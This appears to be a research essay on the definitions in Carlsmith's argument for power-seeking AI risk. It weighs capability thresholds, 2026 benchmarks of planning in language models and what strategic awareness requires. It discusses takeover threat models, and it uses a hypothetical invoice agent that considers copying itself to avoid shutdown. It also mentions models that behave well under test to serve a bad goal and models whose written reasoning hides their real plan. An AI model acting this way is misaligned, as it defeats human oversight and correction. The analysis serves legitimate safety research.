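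To isolate the effect of the definition, the same person would have to answer every question twice, under two definitions. One superforecaster did this, giving separate forecasts for two interpretations of strategic awareness. The public spreadsheet gives only the average of the two forecasts for each question (91.5% for timelines, 89% for incentives and 49% for alignment difficulty), so readers can't tell how much the forecasts differed between interpretations.

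## How capable must a system be, and at what?

Carlsmith's capability condition requires a system to outperform the best humans at something that brings power, however narrow the skill and whatever the price. An AI that beat every human hacker but could do nothing else would meet it. An AI that did the work of a large research institute slightly worse than the institute's staff, at a hundredth of the cost, would not, although it might well change the world more. Anyone applying the condition to the AI of 2026 also has to decide what counts as a task, who the best humans are and how much of the work people may still do.

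### Tasks, experts and organisations

A pocket calculator outperforms the best humans at arithmetic, which engineers need, but the definition excludes it only because owning one brings nobody significant power. Scientific research includes choosing a question, designing experiments, carrying them out and interpreting the results, and a system could be superhuman at three of these and poor at the fourth. The more finely someone divides tasks, the sooner some system will outperform people at one of the parts, so they also have to ask how much power each part would bring on its own.

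Garfinkel raised a related difficulty in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which is that tasks such as engineering are mostly carried out by networks of people and machines rather than by individuals. Thousands of people with different skills have worked on the continued development of the International Space Station, for example. Carlsmith agreed. "The best humans" at engineering could therefore mean the best engineer or the best engineering organisation, which is a far higher bar. The phrase suggests individuals, but the requirement that a system almost fully automate the task suggests organisations, because a machine that designs parts better than any engineer still can't develop a space station unless it also coordinates the work.

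Garfinkel expected a system able to do all this to be a large assembly of distinct parts, and thought this might matter a great deal for the rest of the argument. Carlsmith was unsure, but accepted that thinking of such a system as an agent could mislead. He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicted its behaviour as if it were a very big human would often be wrong.

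### Power in 2021 or power now

Carlsmith's comments on the same review also explain why the definition refers to "today's world". Garfinkel had suggested merging the capability and awareness conditions into a single test of whether a system can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith preferred to measure capability against the world as it stood when he wrote. Systems that would have been powerful in 2021 therefore still count as APS in a future where they gain little power because everyone has built up their defences. He also objected that Garfinkel's test would include a system that can work out how to take power but doesn't use its plans to pursue anything.

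So "today" still means 2021. Fixing the date separates whether capable systems exist, which belongs to the timelines premise, from whether the world can withstand them, which belongs mainly to the disempowerment premise. If the standard were updated over time, every improvement in defences would raise it, and forecasters would have to predict the computer security of 2070 before they could say whether APS systems would exist by then. An arms race between AI attackers and AI defenders could then also continue indefinitely without any system qualifying.

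The date also affects the human baseline. Hackers in 2026 work with AI tools, and a machine can outperform a hacker who has access to that same machine only if the hacker adds nothing useful. If 2021 is the standard, the fair comparison is with people working without such tools.

### Stricter thresholds

Most of the well-known alternatives are stricter than advanced capability, but several also admit systems that Carlsmith's condition excludes.

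| Threshold | What it requires | Systems it drops | Systems it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers | Superhuman specialists, and superhuman generalists that cost more than people | Perhaps machines that beat ordinary workers at everything but not the best ones |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | No agreed meaning, but often roughly human competence across most intellectual tasks | Superhuman specialists | Generalists that match an ordinary person but no expert |
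| Superintelligence | Greatly exceeding human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest | Specialists, and generalists only slightly better than the best people | None |
| Transformative AI | Causing a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Superhuman systems that few people use | Systems no better than people that change the economy by being cheap and numerous |
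| Decisive strategic advantage | Enough of a lead over everyone else to dominate the world | Systems that are dangerous only in combination, or that equally strong rivals hold in check | Systems whose lead comes from resources rather than skill |

Carlsmith preferred full automation as the standard but did not think the threat required it. A system that outdoes every scientist, strategist and hacker but cannot repair a roof would not meet that standard. Many specialised machines could meet it together, because it concerns what machines in general can do.

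He was less happy with "AGI". Some people use the term for a system that performs as well as a human, and others for one that learns as well as a human. A system that learns that well may not yet have learned to do anything useful, so it would be an AGI under the second definition but have no advanced capability. He observed that the term sometimes means little more than "the big AI thing".

Transformative AI poses a different problem because it is defined by its effects. The permanent disempowerment of humanity would itself be a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, so any AI that caused it would be transformative by definition, whatever else it was like. Someone who started from the premise that transformative AI will arrive would therefore be assuming part of what the later premises are supposed to establish. Carlsmith describes transformation of that sort as the result,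 not the cause. Similarly, epidemiologists forecasting deaths from a new virus can start from how easily it spreads, which they can measure in advance, but they gain nothing by starting from whether it will cause a deadly epidemic.

Some people instead define transformative AI by a rate of economic growth. Unlike a definition that automatically includes every catastrophe, this one may omit some, since AI systems could disempower humanity without the economy growing at any particular rate.

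Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" assumes even more. A system with such an advantage can already take over, so if its objectives are bad, the disempowerment premise adds little. With this threshold, the product of the premises would also omit catastrophes in which many systems take power together and none dominates. Carlsmith's version includes these because it counts power-seeking in aggregate.

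### Mathematics, security and persuasion

In one clear case, AI outperformed the best human mathematicians. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

This meets the requirement for superior performance at settling a stated problem. But that task is only part of a mathematician's job, which also includes choosing which problems to work on and explaining why results are true. It is also unclear whether the task confers enough power to count, since most theorems bring their discoverers very little.

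Cryptography is an exception, because breaking codes and forging signatures can be very valuable. Hackers can exploit a weakness that a mathematician finds in a widely used code, although finding weaknesses is only part of hacking.

How much power this ability brings depends on the date chosen. In 2021, an intelligence service would have paid a lot for a machine that could find such weaknesses in secret. The ability brings much less power if defenders have the same machine, because they can look for the weaknesses first and repair them.

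Carlsmith's list also includes persuasion, and a system with few other skills could qualify on that basis. A chatbot can hold a conversation without anyone's help, so it easily meets the automation requirement. Testing the superiority requirement takes a direct contest in which the system and the best human campaigners try to win over similar people.

### AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most careful comparison with experts in AI research. It splits the work between two models to measure skill at designing experiments and interpreting their results separately from programming skill. The model under test describes an experiment in words, reads a report of the results and decides what to try next. A second model, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. The eight tasks cover subjects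 such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many with recent experience at leading companies and universities, and had at least two of them attempt each task with the same coding model. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, so the comparison is close to the 2021 standard. The score is the computing time the best expert on a task needs to reach a result, divided by the time a model needs to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2.

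The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of models' final results, relative to the experts', has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

Once someone has set the problem, the two models work without human help, so by Carlsmith's definition they can count as one system that automates a piece of AI research. But they were compared with the best of a few recruits, not with the best researcher in the world. The tasks also give quick feedback, are easy to score, and leave out choosing which problem to work on, which may be the most valuable part of a researcher's judgement.

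It is harder to tell how much of the whole job remains. Jaffe and Sherburn cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that agents already automate a large amount of AI research and development inside the leading companies.

An outside assessment supports this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't easily check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

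Even if the estimate is right, doubling the speed of work is far from fully automating it. Suppose AI does a share *s* of a project instantly, and people do the rest one step after another at their old pace. The project then goes 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as fast, so AI must do half the work to double the speed and 90% to make it ten times as fast. Real projects are more complicated, but people can remain indispensable to work that AI has greatly accelerated.

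Other evidence measures only how much AI helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This shows that the newer model is a better assistant, but not that it could replace the participants.

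### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first estimates how long each of a large set of tasks takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

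P(success on a task of length *t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time, and *b* is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*. The horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can keep working.

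METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, reached about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She had predicted in January that the best models would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too conservative. The interval was wide because the models could already do nearly all of METR's tasks, and in May METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

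Statistical re-analyses support the trend more than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human task times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

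A long horizon is not enough to meet the capability condition. METR's human testers are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, not the best in their fields, and they lack the background knowledge of someone who does the task for a living. A system that succeeds half the time is also too unreliable for full automation. The tasks are mostly in software and have clear goals that a program can check. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

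*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, addresses some of these limits by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, models continued to improve exponentially on tasks where a program can check the answer but did worse on work that calls for judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they fell short of humans. METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

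The gap is wider in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements, but it also suggests that success on tidy tasks carries over poorly to messy ones. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, which makes it easier to train models.

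### Business and political strategy

Strategy, which is on Carlsmith's list, is much harder to test. A business or political strategy may take years to succeed or fail, luck plays a large part, and nobody can rerun an election to try a different strategy. No test described here compares a model with the best chief executives, campaign managers or generals.

The closest evidence is about more ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, including the two models that lead Epoch's overall capability index. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Since AI abilities are so uneven, this doesn't prove that the same models would be poor strategists. But strategy has more in common with these tasks, and with the judgement tasks in METR's update, than with proving theorems, so it is probably among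 the last items on the list that AI will master.

### Which readings do today's models meet?

| Reading of the capability condition | Do models of late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|
| One narrow task, compared with individual experts working without AI | Probably, for designing and interpreting AI experiments once someone has set the problem |
| One narrow task, compared with experts who use the same AI | Unclear, since the main comparisons with experts don't test this |
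| One whole field, such as AI research, almost fully automated | Not on the public evidence, though AI reportedly does a large amount of the work at leading companies |
| One whole field, compared with the best organisation | No |
| Several whole fields | No |
| Roughly any task, better and more cheaply than human workers | No |

Carlsmith's text rules out some of these readings. A system need not master several fields, and his comments to Garfinkel fix the standard at 2021, so it need not beat experts who use AI themselves. He left open how large a task has to be. Someone can reasonably say that current models have advanced capability if they count designing and interpreting AI experiments as a task, accept the experts in *TasteVal* as a stand-in for "the best humans", and think this skill would have brought significant power in 2021. The last condition seems plausible, since a company that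 needed half its rivals' computing time to reach the same results would have had a large advantage.

If the task must be as large as "scientific research", models don't yet qualify. They may soon, if their efficiency at designing experiments keeps doubling every three months and their judgement improves with it. Accepting smaller tasks fits better with Carlsmith's decision to err on the side of including weaker systems, but because weaker systems then qualify, qualifying implies little about how dangerous a system is.

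## When does a system plan, rather than merely produce plans?

Carlsmith counts a system that writes a good plan on request, such as a business plan, as an agentic planner only if it chooses what to write in order to promote an objective of its own. This matters because a written plan for gaining power has no effect until someone acts on it, whereas a system that chooses its actions by their results can seek power as a way to achieve its objective.

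Two systems could write identical business plans, one by imitating plans in its training data and the other by working out which wording would persuade the reader to invest. To tell them apart, someone has to examine their internal workings or change the situation and see whether the output changes. If told that the reader invests only in companies that admit their weaknesses, the second system would revise the plan to admit some.

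### An inner standard and a predictive standard

By the inner standard, a system plans only if it actually predicts the results of possible actions, compares them and chooses on that basis. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith explained the business-plan case in roughly these terms, saying that the model is not predicting the consequences of its text and weighing them against others it might prefer.

Under the predictive standard, which Carlsmith adopted in 2021, a system plans if treating it as a planner predicts its behaviour well. One reason to prefer this standard is that the distinction between planning and habit becomes less clear on close inspection. Carlsmith pointed out that all complex thought consists of many simpler steps, and each step on its own can look like a reflex.

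The predictive standard needs two additions before anyone can apply it. First, the planning description must predict behaviour better than a simpler one does. "It wants the room to be at 20 degrees" predicts a thermostat's behaviour fairly well, but "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees" predicts it better. If someone holds a candle to the sensor, the heating goes off and the room gets cold. A planner that wanted a warm room and understood the candle's effect on the sensor would avoid this.

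The second addition is that the predictions must hold in unfamiliar circumstances. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn behaves as if it were planning for winter. If it would keep burying them in a heated enclosure with food all year round, it is probably following an instinct. The power-seeking argument depends on this addition because a real opportunity to take power will usually differ from anything in a system's training. A planner can work out what to do in that situation, but a system that has only useful habits may have none that fits.

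| System | Inner standard | Predictive standard |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No, since a simpler description predicts better |
| AlphaGo | Yes, since it searches through possible moves | Yes, within Go |
| A network with a good habit for each familiar situation | No | Yes in familiar situations, but not in new ones |
| A planner with a badly mistaken map of its surroundings | Yes | Only for an observer who knows about the mistakes |
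| GPT-3 writing a business plan on request | Probably not | No, if the expected results make no difference to what it writes |

A system can meet either standard without meeting the other. The network of habits can pass the predictive standard and fail the inner one, and the planner with the bad map can do the reverse. The two standards would agree more often if observers could test a system in every possible situation, because no network could store a separate habit for each. Real tests cover only a few situations, so observers are more likely to mistake habits for planning.

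Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two reasons not to judge a system's goals by its behaviour alone. A system may pursue a goal but fail at the task because it lacks a skill. And a system with a bad goal may behave well during a test because doing so serves that goal.

### Can a frozen network plan?

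Ben Garfinkel's comments and Carlsmith's replies in *Alignment report reviewer questions* show that the two understand "planning" differently. Garfinkel starts from a system's policy, the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. A system can improve its policy by trying things in the real world and learning from the results, or by simulating what would happen under different policies and learning from those predictions.

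Garfinkel calls the use of a simulation "planning" when the simulation is internal to the system. AlphaGo plans when it plays out sequences of moves before choosing one. Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand, practised handling a Rubik's cube in a simulation, but he would call this learning, because the simulation seems external to the system.

On this view, planning isn't necessarily tied to any kind of behaviour. Simulated and real experience can substitute for each other, so a system that never plans could learn to do anything a planner does, given enough practice. A chess program, for example, can learn to protect its queen by playing many games. Planning might still add to the danger by making changes in behaviour harder to notice. A system that learned to murder by trial and error would raise many alarms, whereas one that practised in a simulation nobody could interpret might raise none.

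Garfinkel also doubted that a feedforward network with frozen weights could plan, no matter how large it was or how long it had been trained. Such a network passes each input once through a fixed series of layers, and nothing it does afterwards changes how it will respond to the same input. He proposed that a planner must be able to improve at some tasks without learning from new experience. For example, someone who thinks for a few minutes before running several errands will probably find a better route than if they had set off at once.

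A simple feedforward network gets no extra time to think. Garfinkel thought that a recurrent network, whose state at each step depends on its state at the previous one, might be able to use that time. He wrote that the most relevant evidence that planning can emerge by itself would be models that perform dramatically better when given more time to think.

Carlsmith replied that they were using different concepts of planning. He was interested in planning that determines what a system does in a particular case, whether or not it changes the system's policy. A network with frozen weights could plan in this sense by predicting the results of several actions as the input passes through its layers, then choosing the action with the best predicted result.

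He also worried about planning that a policy performs, however the policy was produced. If engineers trained a system only on real experience and it ended up devising a different takeover scheme for each new situation, the lack of simulations in its training would not be reassuring.

He also doubted that practice could replace planning at every task. One of his examples is arriving on a new planet and building a working car from its strange materials by a deadline. The system would have no record of earlier attempts to copy, so it is hard to see how it could do this without predicting the results of its actions.

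Carlsmith's concept fits the power-seeking argument better, because the argument is about what a system will do when it could gain power. Garfinkel's concept is more useful for asking whether developers would notice the danger emerging.

### Reasoning models and time to think

Garfinkel's test is now easy to apply to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The model's weights stay fixed while it writes, and it produces each token (a word or part of a word) in a single pass through its layers. But it takes in everything it has written so far before producing the next token, so its earlier conclusions can influence its later ones, as they could in a recurrent network.

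Developers build these models because long chains of thought greatly improve performance on many hard problems, especially in mathematics and programming. The models learn nothing from new experience between receiving a question and answering it, so they pass the test.

Garfinkel offered the test only as a necessary condition for planning, so passing it does not prove that a model plans. A person doing long division also does better with more time and a sheet of paper, but is not comparing the results of different actions. Long chains of thought show that a model can build on its own intermediate results, but whether it is planning depends on what those results are. A coding agent that writes "this fix would break the login page" and then chooses another fix appears to be planning in Carlsmith's sense.

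A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its decision. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote out reasoning that justified it. Later work found the same in reasoning models. Maar and colleagues take this as a sign of hidden planning, in which the model has the answer before it writes the reasoning and shapes the reasoning to reach it. So a written plan may have no influence on what a model does, and the model may also have a plan that it never writes down.

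They also cite an objection from Kambhampati and colleagues that a system which takes constant time to produce each token cannot be reasoning in a principled way on its own. This resembles Garfinkel's doubt about frozen networks. The objection is serious for elaborate planning within a single pass but much weaker for a chain of thought, because a model that writes 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 passes, and each pass can use the results of earlier ones.

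### Behaviour driven by planning

Carlsmith's 2021 definition covers making plans and executing them in a single phrase. His 2025 essay separates three conditions, as part of a longer list of what an AI needs before it will seek power in the way he fears (the rest of the list concerns its awareness, motives and incentives):

- **Agentic planning.** The system can search over plans for achieving outcomes, choose between them by some criterion and carry them out.
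- **Planning-driven behaviour.** In the case at hand, this process is what determines the system's behaviour.
- **Adequate execution coherence.** The system's later behaviour is consistent enough for it to carry out the plan it chose, instead of abandoning or undermining it.

A chess grandmaster can calculate many moves ahead throughout the game, but she usually plays the opening from memory, so planning doesn't drive her first few moves. Carlsmith's example of a failure of coherence is a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't.

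Under the 2021 definition, a system that plans only some of the time still counts, whereas the 2025 conditions apply to a particular occasion. A model might plan carefully when it debugs software but respond without planning when someone leaves a password within its reach. This model meets the 2021 planning condition, but planning would not lead it to misuse the password. Someone who counts every system that can plan should therefore give the later premises a lower probability than someone who counts only systems whose planning drives what they do when power is available.

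Carlsmith judges in a footnote that existing AI agents already meet all three conditions, "at least in weak forms", but he does not describe a test. METR's results on long software tasks are some indirect evidence of coherence, since to complete work that takes a person many hours, an agent has to stay on course through many steps or recover from mistakes. They are weaker evidence that the agent chose that course by comparing it with others.

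### Planners built from parts that do not plan

Carlsmith's automated chief executive is a planner, although none of its parts is. The program that generates business plans does not rank them, and the program that predicts their earnings would make the same predictions if nobody used them. Once engineers connect the programs, the combination predicts results, compares them and acts on the comparison, so it meets the inner standard as well as the predictive one. If the engineers replaced the earnings program with one that predicts market share, the company would pursue that instead, even with the other programs unchanged.

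Carlsmith stresses that the engineers deliberately designed the system to plan, using separate components to do it. This arrangement makes oversight easier, because a human panel could replace the program that predicts whether people would call a plan legal and ethical. But people are slow, and as the other components get faster, companies will face pressure to automate the panel too. In the 2025 essay, he applies his analysis to a modular agent as a whole, unless people make up a significant part of it, in which case he does not count it as an AI agent.

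Garfinkel suggested a definition of APS systems that would exclude a loose network of thousands of separate models, and gave his reasons in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Human psychology may be a poor guide to such a network, and institutional design a better one. Interpreting a single neural network may be less of a problem than understanding a large organisation. If something goes wrong, the cause may be how people connected the models rather than how they trained any of them, in which case keeping humans involved at key points may work much better. He was also generally more optimistic about a world where power-seeking emerges only from interactions between systems.

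Carlsmith agreed with much of this, including the optimism, but was reluctant to exclude modular systems. He did not want people to conclude that because AI will be modular, none of his worries apply. He also argued that modularity matters only if it helps people understand or control a system. For example, a trained network might have distinct internal parts for different jobs without being any easier to control. And if engineers have to use machine learning even for basic components, much of the important thinking may happen inside them, where it is hard to inspect.

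If the definition excluded loose networks, they could still cause a catastrophe, but the product of the six premises would not count it. The definition would still cover a typical language-model agent. Such an agent has several parts, including a program that runs the loop, a memory and some tools, but a single model does most of the thinking. A company that connected thousands of different models would be harder to classify.

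### Looking ahead inside language models

A language model produces text one token at a time, so it could in principle write without looking ahead. Researchers have used rhyming couplets to test whether models do look ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts two ways of writing the second line. A model can improvise, choosing each word as it comes and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it can plan, choosing the rhyming word first and writing the rest of the line to lead up to it.

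In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed as well as the last word, as would be expected if the model were planning. Maar and colleagues note that this evidence consists of a small number of examples from one proprietary model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

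*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets out two conditions for calling such a mechanism planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word or idea (forward planning), and the same representation must also cause it to write a lead-up that suits that word (backward planning). Being able to read the future word from the model's internal activity is not enough, because an observer could also predict many future outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and counting upwards takes no planning.

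In one task, Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the internal features for the planned noun made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them improved performance in cases where a model had failed.

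The accountant example bears directly on Garfinkel's doubt about frozen networks. With its weights frozen, the model works backwards in a single pass, choosing "an" because of a word it has not yet written. This is a very small piece of planning, and less than Carlsmith requires of an agentic planner. The experiment doesn't show the model comparing the results of different sentences.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning with couplets. When they altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the new lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the old lines had. The models mostly seemed to start the second line with little preparation, detect that it was about to end, and then retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

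Maar and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, describing hidden planning as universal among the 23 open models they tested, which had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between first lines with one rhyme and those with another, then added that difference at a single token while the model was writing. Models usually produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed successfully without steering. Steering could also change the middle of the line. Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" normally and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

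To test backward planning, the models were given only the second line, with its last word removed, and asked to fill the gap. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, even without the first line.

The two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues tested whether the lead-up favours the intended rhyme at all, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a new lead-up favours a new rhyme more than the old one did. A weak effect could pass the first test but fail the second. The point of intervention also matters, because changing a model's internal activity at the last word of the first line is a little like replacing that word. Even a model that improvised the second line, and used that word only when choosing the rhyme, would then change its rhyme.

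Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the last word of a couplet's first line with the line break that follows it, in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Five of the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, accounted for about 90% of the effect. In every other model, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models had the information at the line break but didn't use it there, and kept relying on the first line's last word.

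Planning even one line ahead varies between models and is often weak. Most of these models are far smaller than the best models of 2026, and their training may have done little to encourage planning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this is because a model that wrongly predicts "a" during ordinary training is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake doesn't affect the next prediction. In reinforcement learning on a model's own output, the model has to continue from its earlier choices, which may encourage more planning. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily for reasoning models, so results from the couplets may understate how much those models plan.

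### Following a goal through a task

Planning benchmarks typically give a model a starting state, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and the model must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Critics such as Valmeekam and Kambhampati found serious weaknesses in the models of 2023 and 2024. Maar and colleagues cite their work, as does *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025). Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models cannot plan by themselves but can help as part of a larger system that checks their suggestions. The larger system would be another planner made of several components.

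Those results are too old to show what reasoning models can do. Such benchmarks are also weak evidence about agentic planning. A high score shows that a model can produce good plans on request, which is not enough under the business-plan rule. A low score shows that the model plans badly, but people also plan badly, and Maar and colleagues point out that people still plan ahead when they speak.

Everitt and colleagues tried to separate how skilled a model is from how fully it uses its skills to reach a goal. Their measure is:

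goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give towers averaging 15 cm, and the model's abilities should allow 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it achieved half of the possible improvement over chance. The score measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has, so an unskilled model can score 1 and still build shorter towers than a skilled model that scores much less.

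To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers tested it on each part of the task separately, then simulated the result of combining the parts at that level of skill. One part was measuring blocks with an unreliable ruler, which the model could use any number of times. In the harder tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes despite random changes to its actions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

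Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then went ahead without them. The better plan it had written was not driving its behaviour. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

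The experiment is already dated. It ran in March and April 2025 and excluded reasoning models because they often made up the environment's responses. Training may also have given the tested models competing goals, such as keeping answers short, which could partly explain their apparent laziness.

Arghal and colleagues studied both the behaviour and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They had it move one square at a time towards a goal in mazes from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. It chose worse moves in larger and more cluttered mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Treating the model as a planner whose only objective is to reach the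 goal therefore predicts its behaviour well but not perfectly.

They also trained a small network to reconstruct the model's representation of the maze from its internal activity. The reconstruction was blurry, but 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, as one would expect from a planner with a faulty map. Some of these matches must be luck, however, since there are only four possible moves, and overall the model's moves fit the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 82.5%).

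A second decoder predicted the model's next ten moves from the same kind of internal activity. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model wrote its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, it was more accurate before the reasoning than after. The model seems to represent a rough route at first and then mainly the next step.

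These findings do not establish that the model uses the route to choose its moves. Its moves did not change when Arghal and colleagues altered its internal activity one layer at a time at the positions where they had read the maze. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, at certain other positions. This matters because most of the models Ma and Rui studied also carried information about the future that they did not use at that point. GPT-OSS-20B comes close to meeting the predictive standard in these mazes, but it is still unclear whether it meets the inner one.

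## What must a system understand about power?

AlphaGo plans well but cannot seek power, because nothing outside the game enters its plans. Carlsmith's strategic awareness condition excludes planners of this kind. How much else it excludes depends on what understanding power involves, and people use that phrase for at least four things:

- general knowledge of how power works, such as what money, passwords or public office allow someone to do
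- situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge that it is an AI and of its own circumstances
- the use of either kind of knowledge in making plans
- actually considering a plan to take power

Suppose a company uses a language-model agent to pay its invoices. On Monday the agent receives an email announcing that the company will shut down "the invoice agent" on Friday.

An agent with only general knowledge could write a good essay on how chief executives survive attempts to remove them. But it would file the email announcing its own shutdown with the other IT notices, because it wouldn't recognize that the email was about itself. An agent that also has situational awareness could tell a manager that it is the program being shut down, but might still schedule payments for the following Monday, after the shutdown, because it doesn't use that knowledge when planning. An agent that uses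 this knowledge would make the payments on Thursday and leave notes for whoever takes over, without looking for ways to prevent the shutdown. An agent that considers a plan to take power would also look at options such as copying itself to another computer, though it might reject them all.

To be strategically aware, a system must have general knowledge of power and use it when planning. It also needs some situational awareness, since Carlsmith's test questions are about what would happen if the system itself had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. But a system can answer both questions without knowing whether someone is testing it, and it never has to consider taking power.

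Other versions of the argument set different requirements. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) lists situational awareness among the preconditions, and takes it to include a system's knowledge of whether it is in training or in use. A system can have situational awareness without strategic awareness, or the reverse. A chatbot could recognise a test without understanding what it would gain from controlling a bank account. Another system could plan with an excellent model of national politics but never assess whether its surroundings are real.

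### Power over what?

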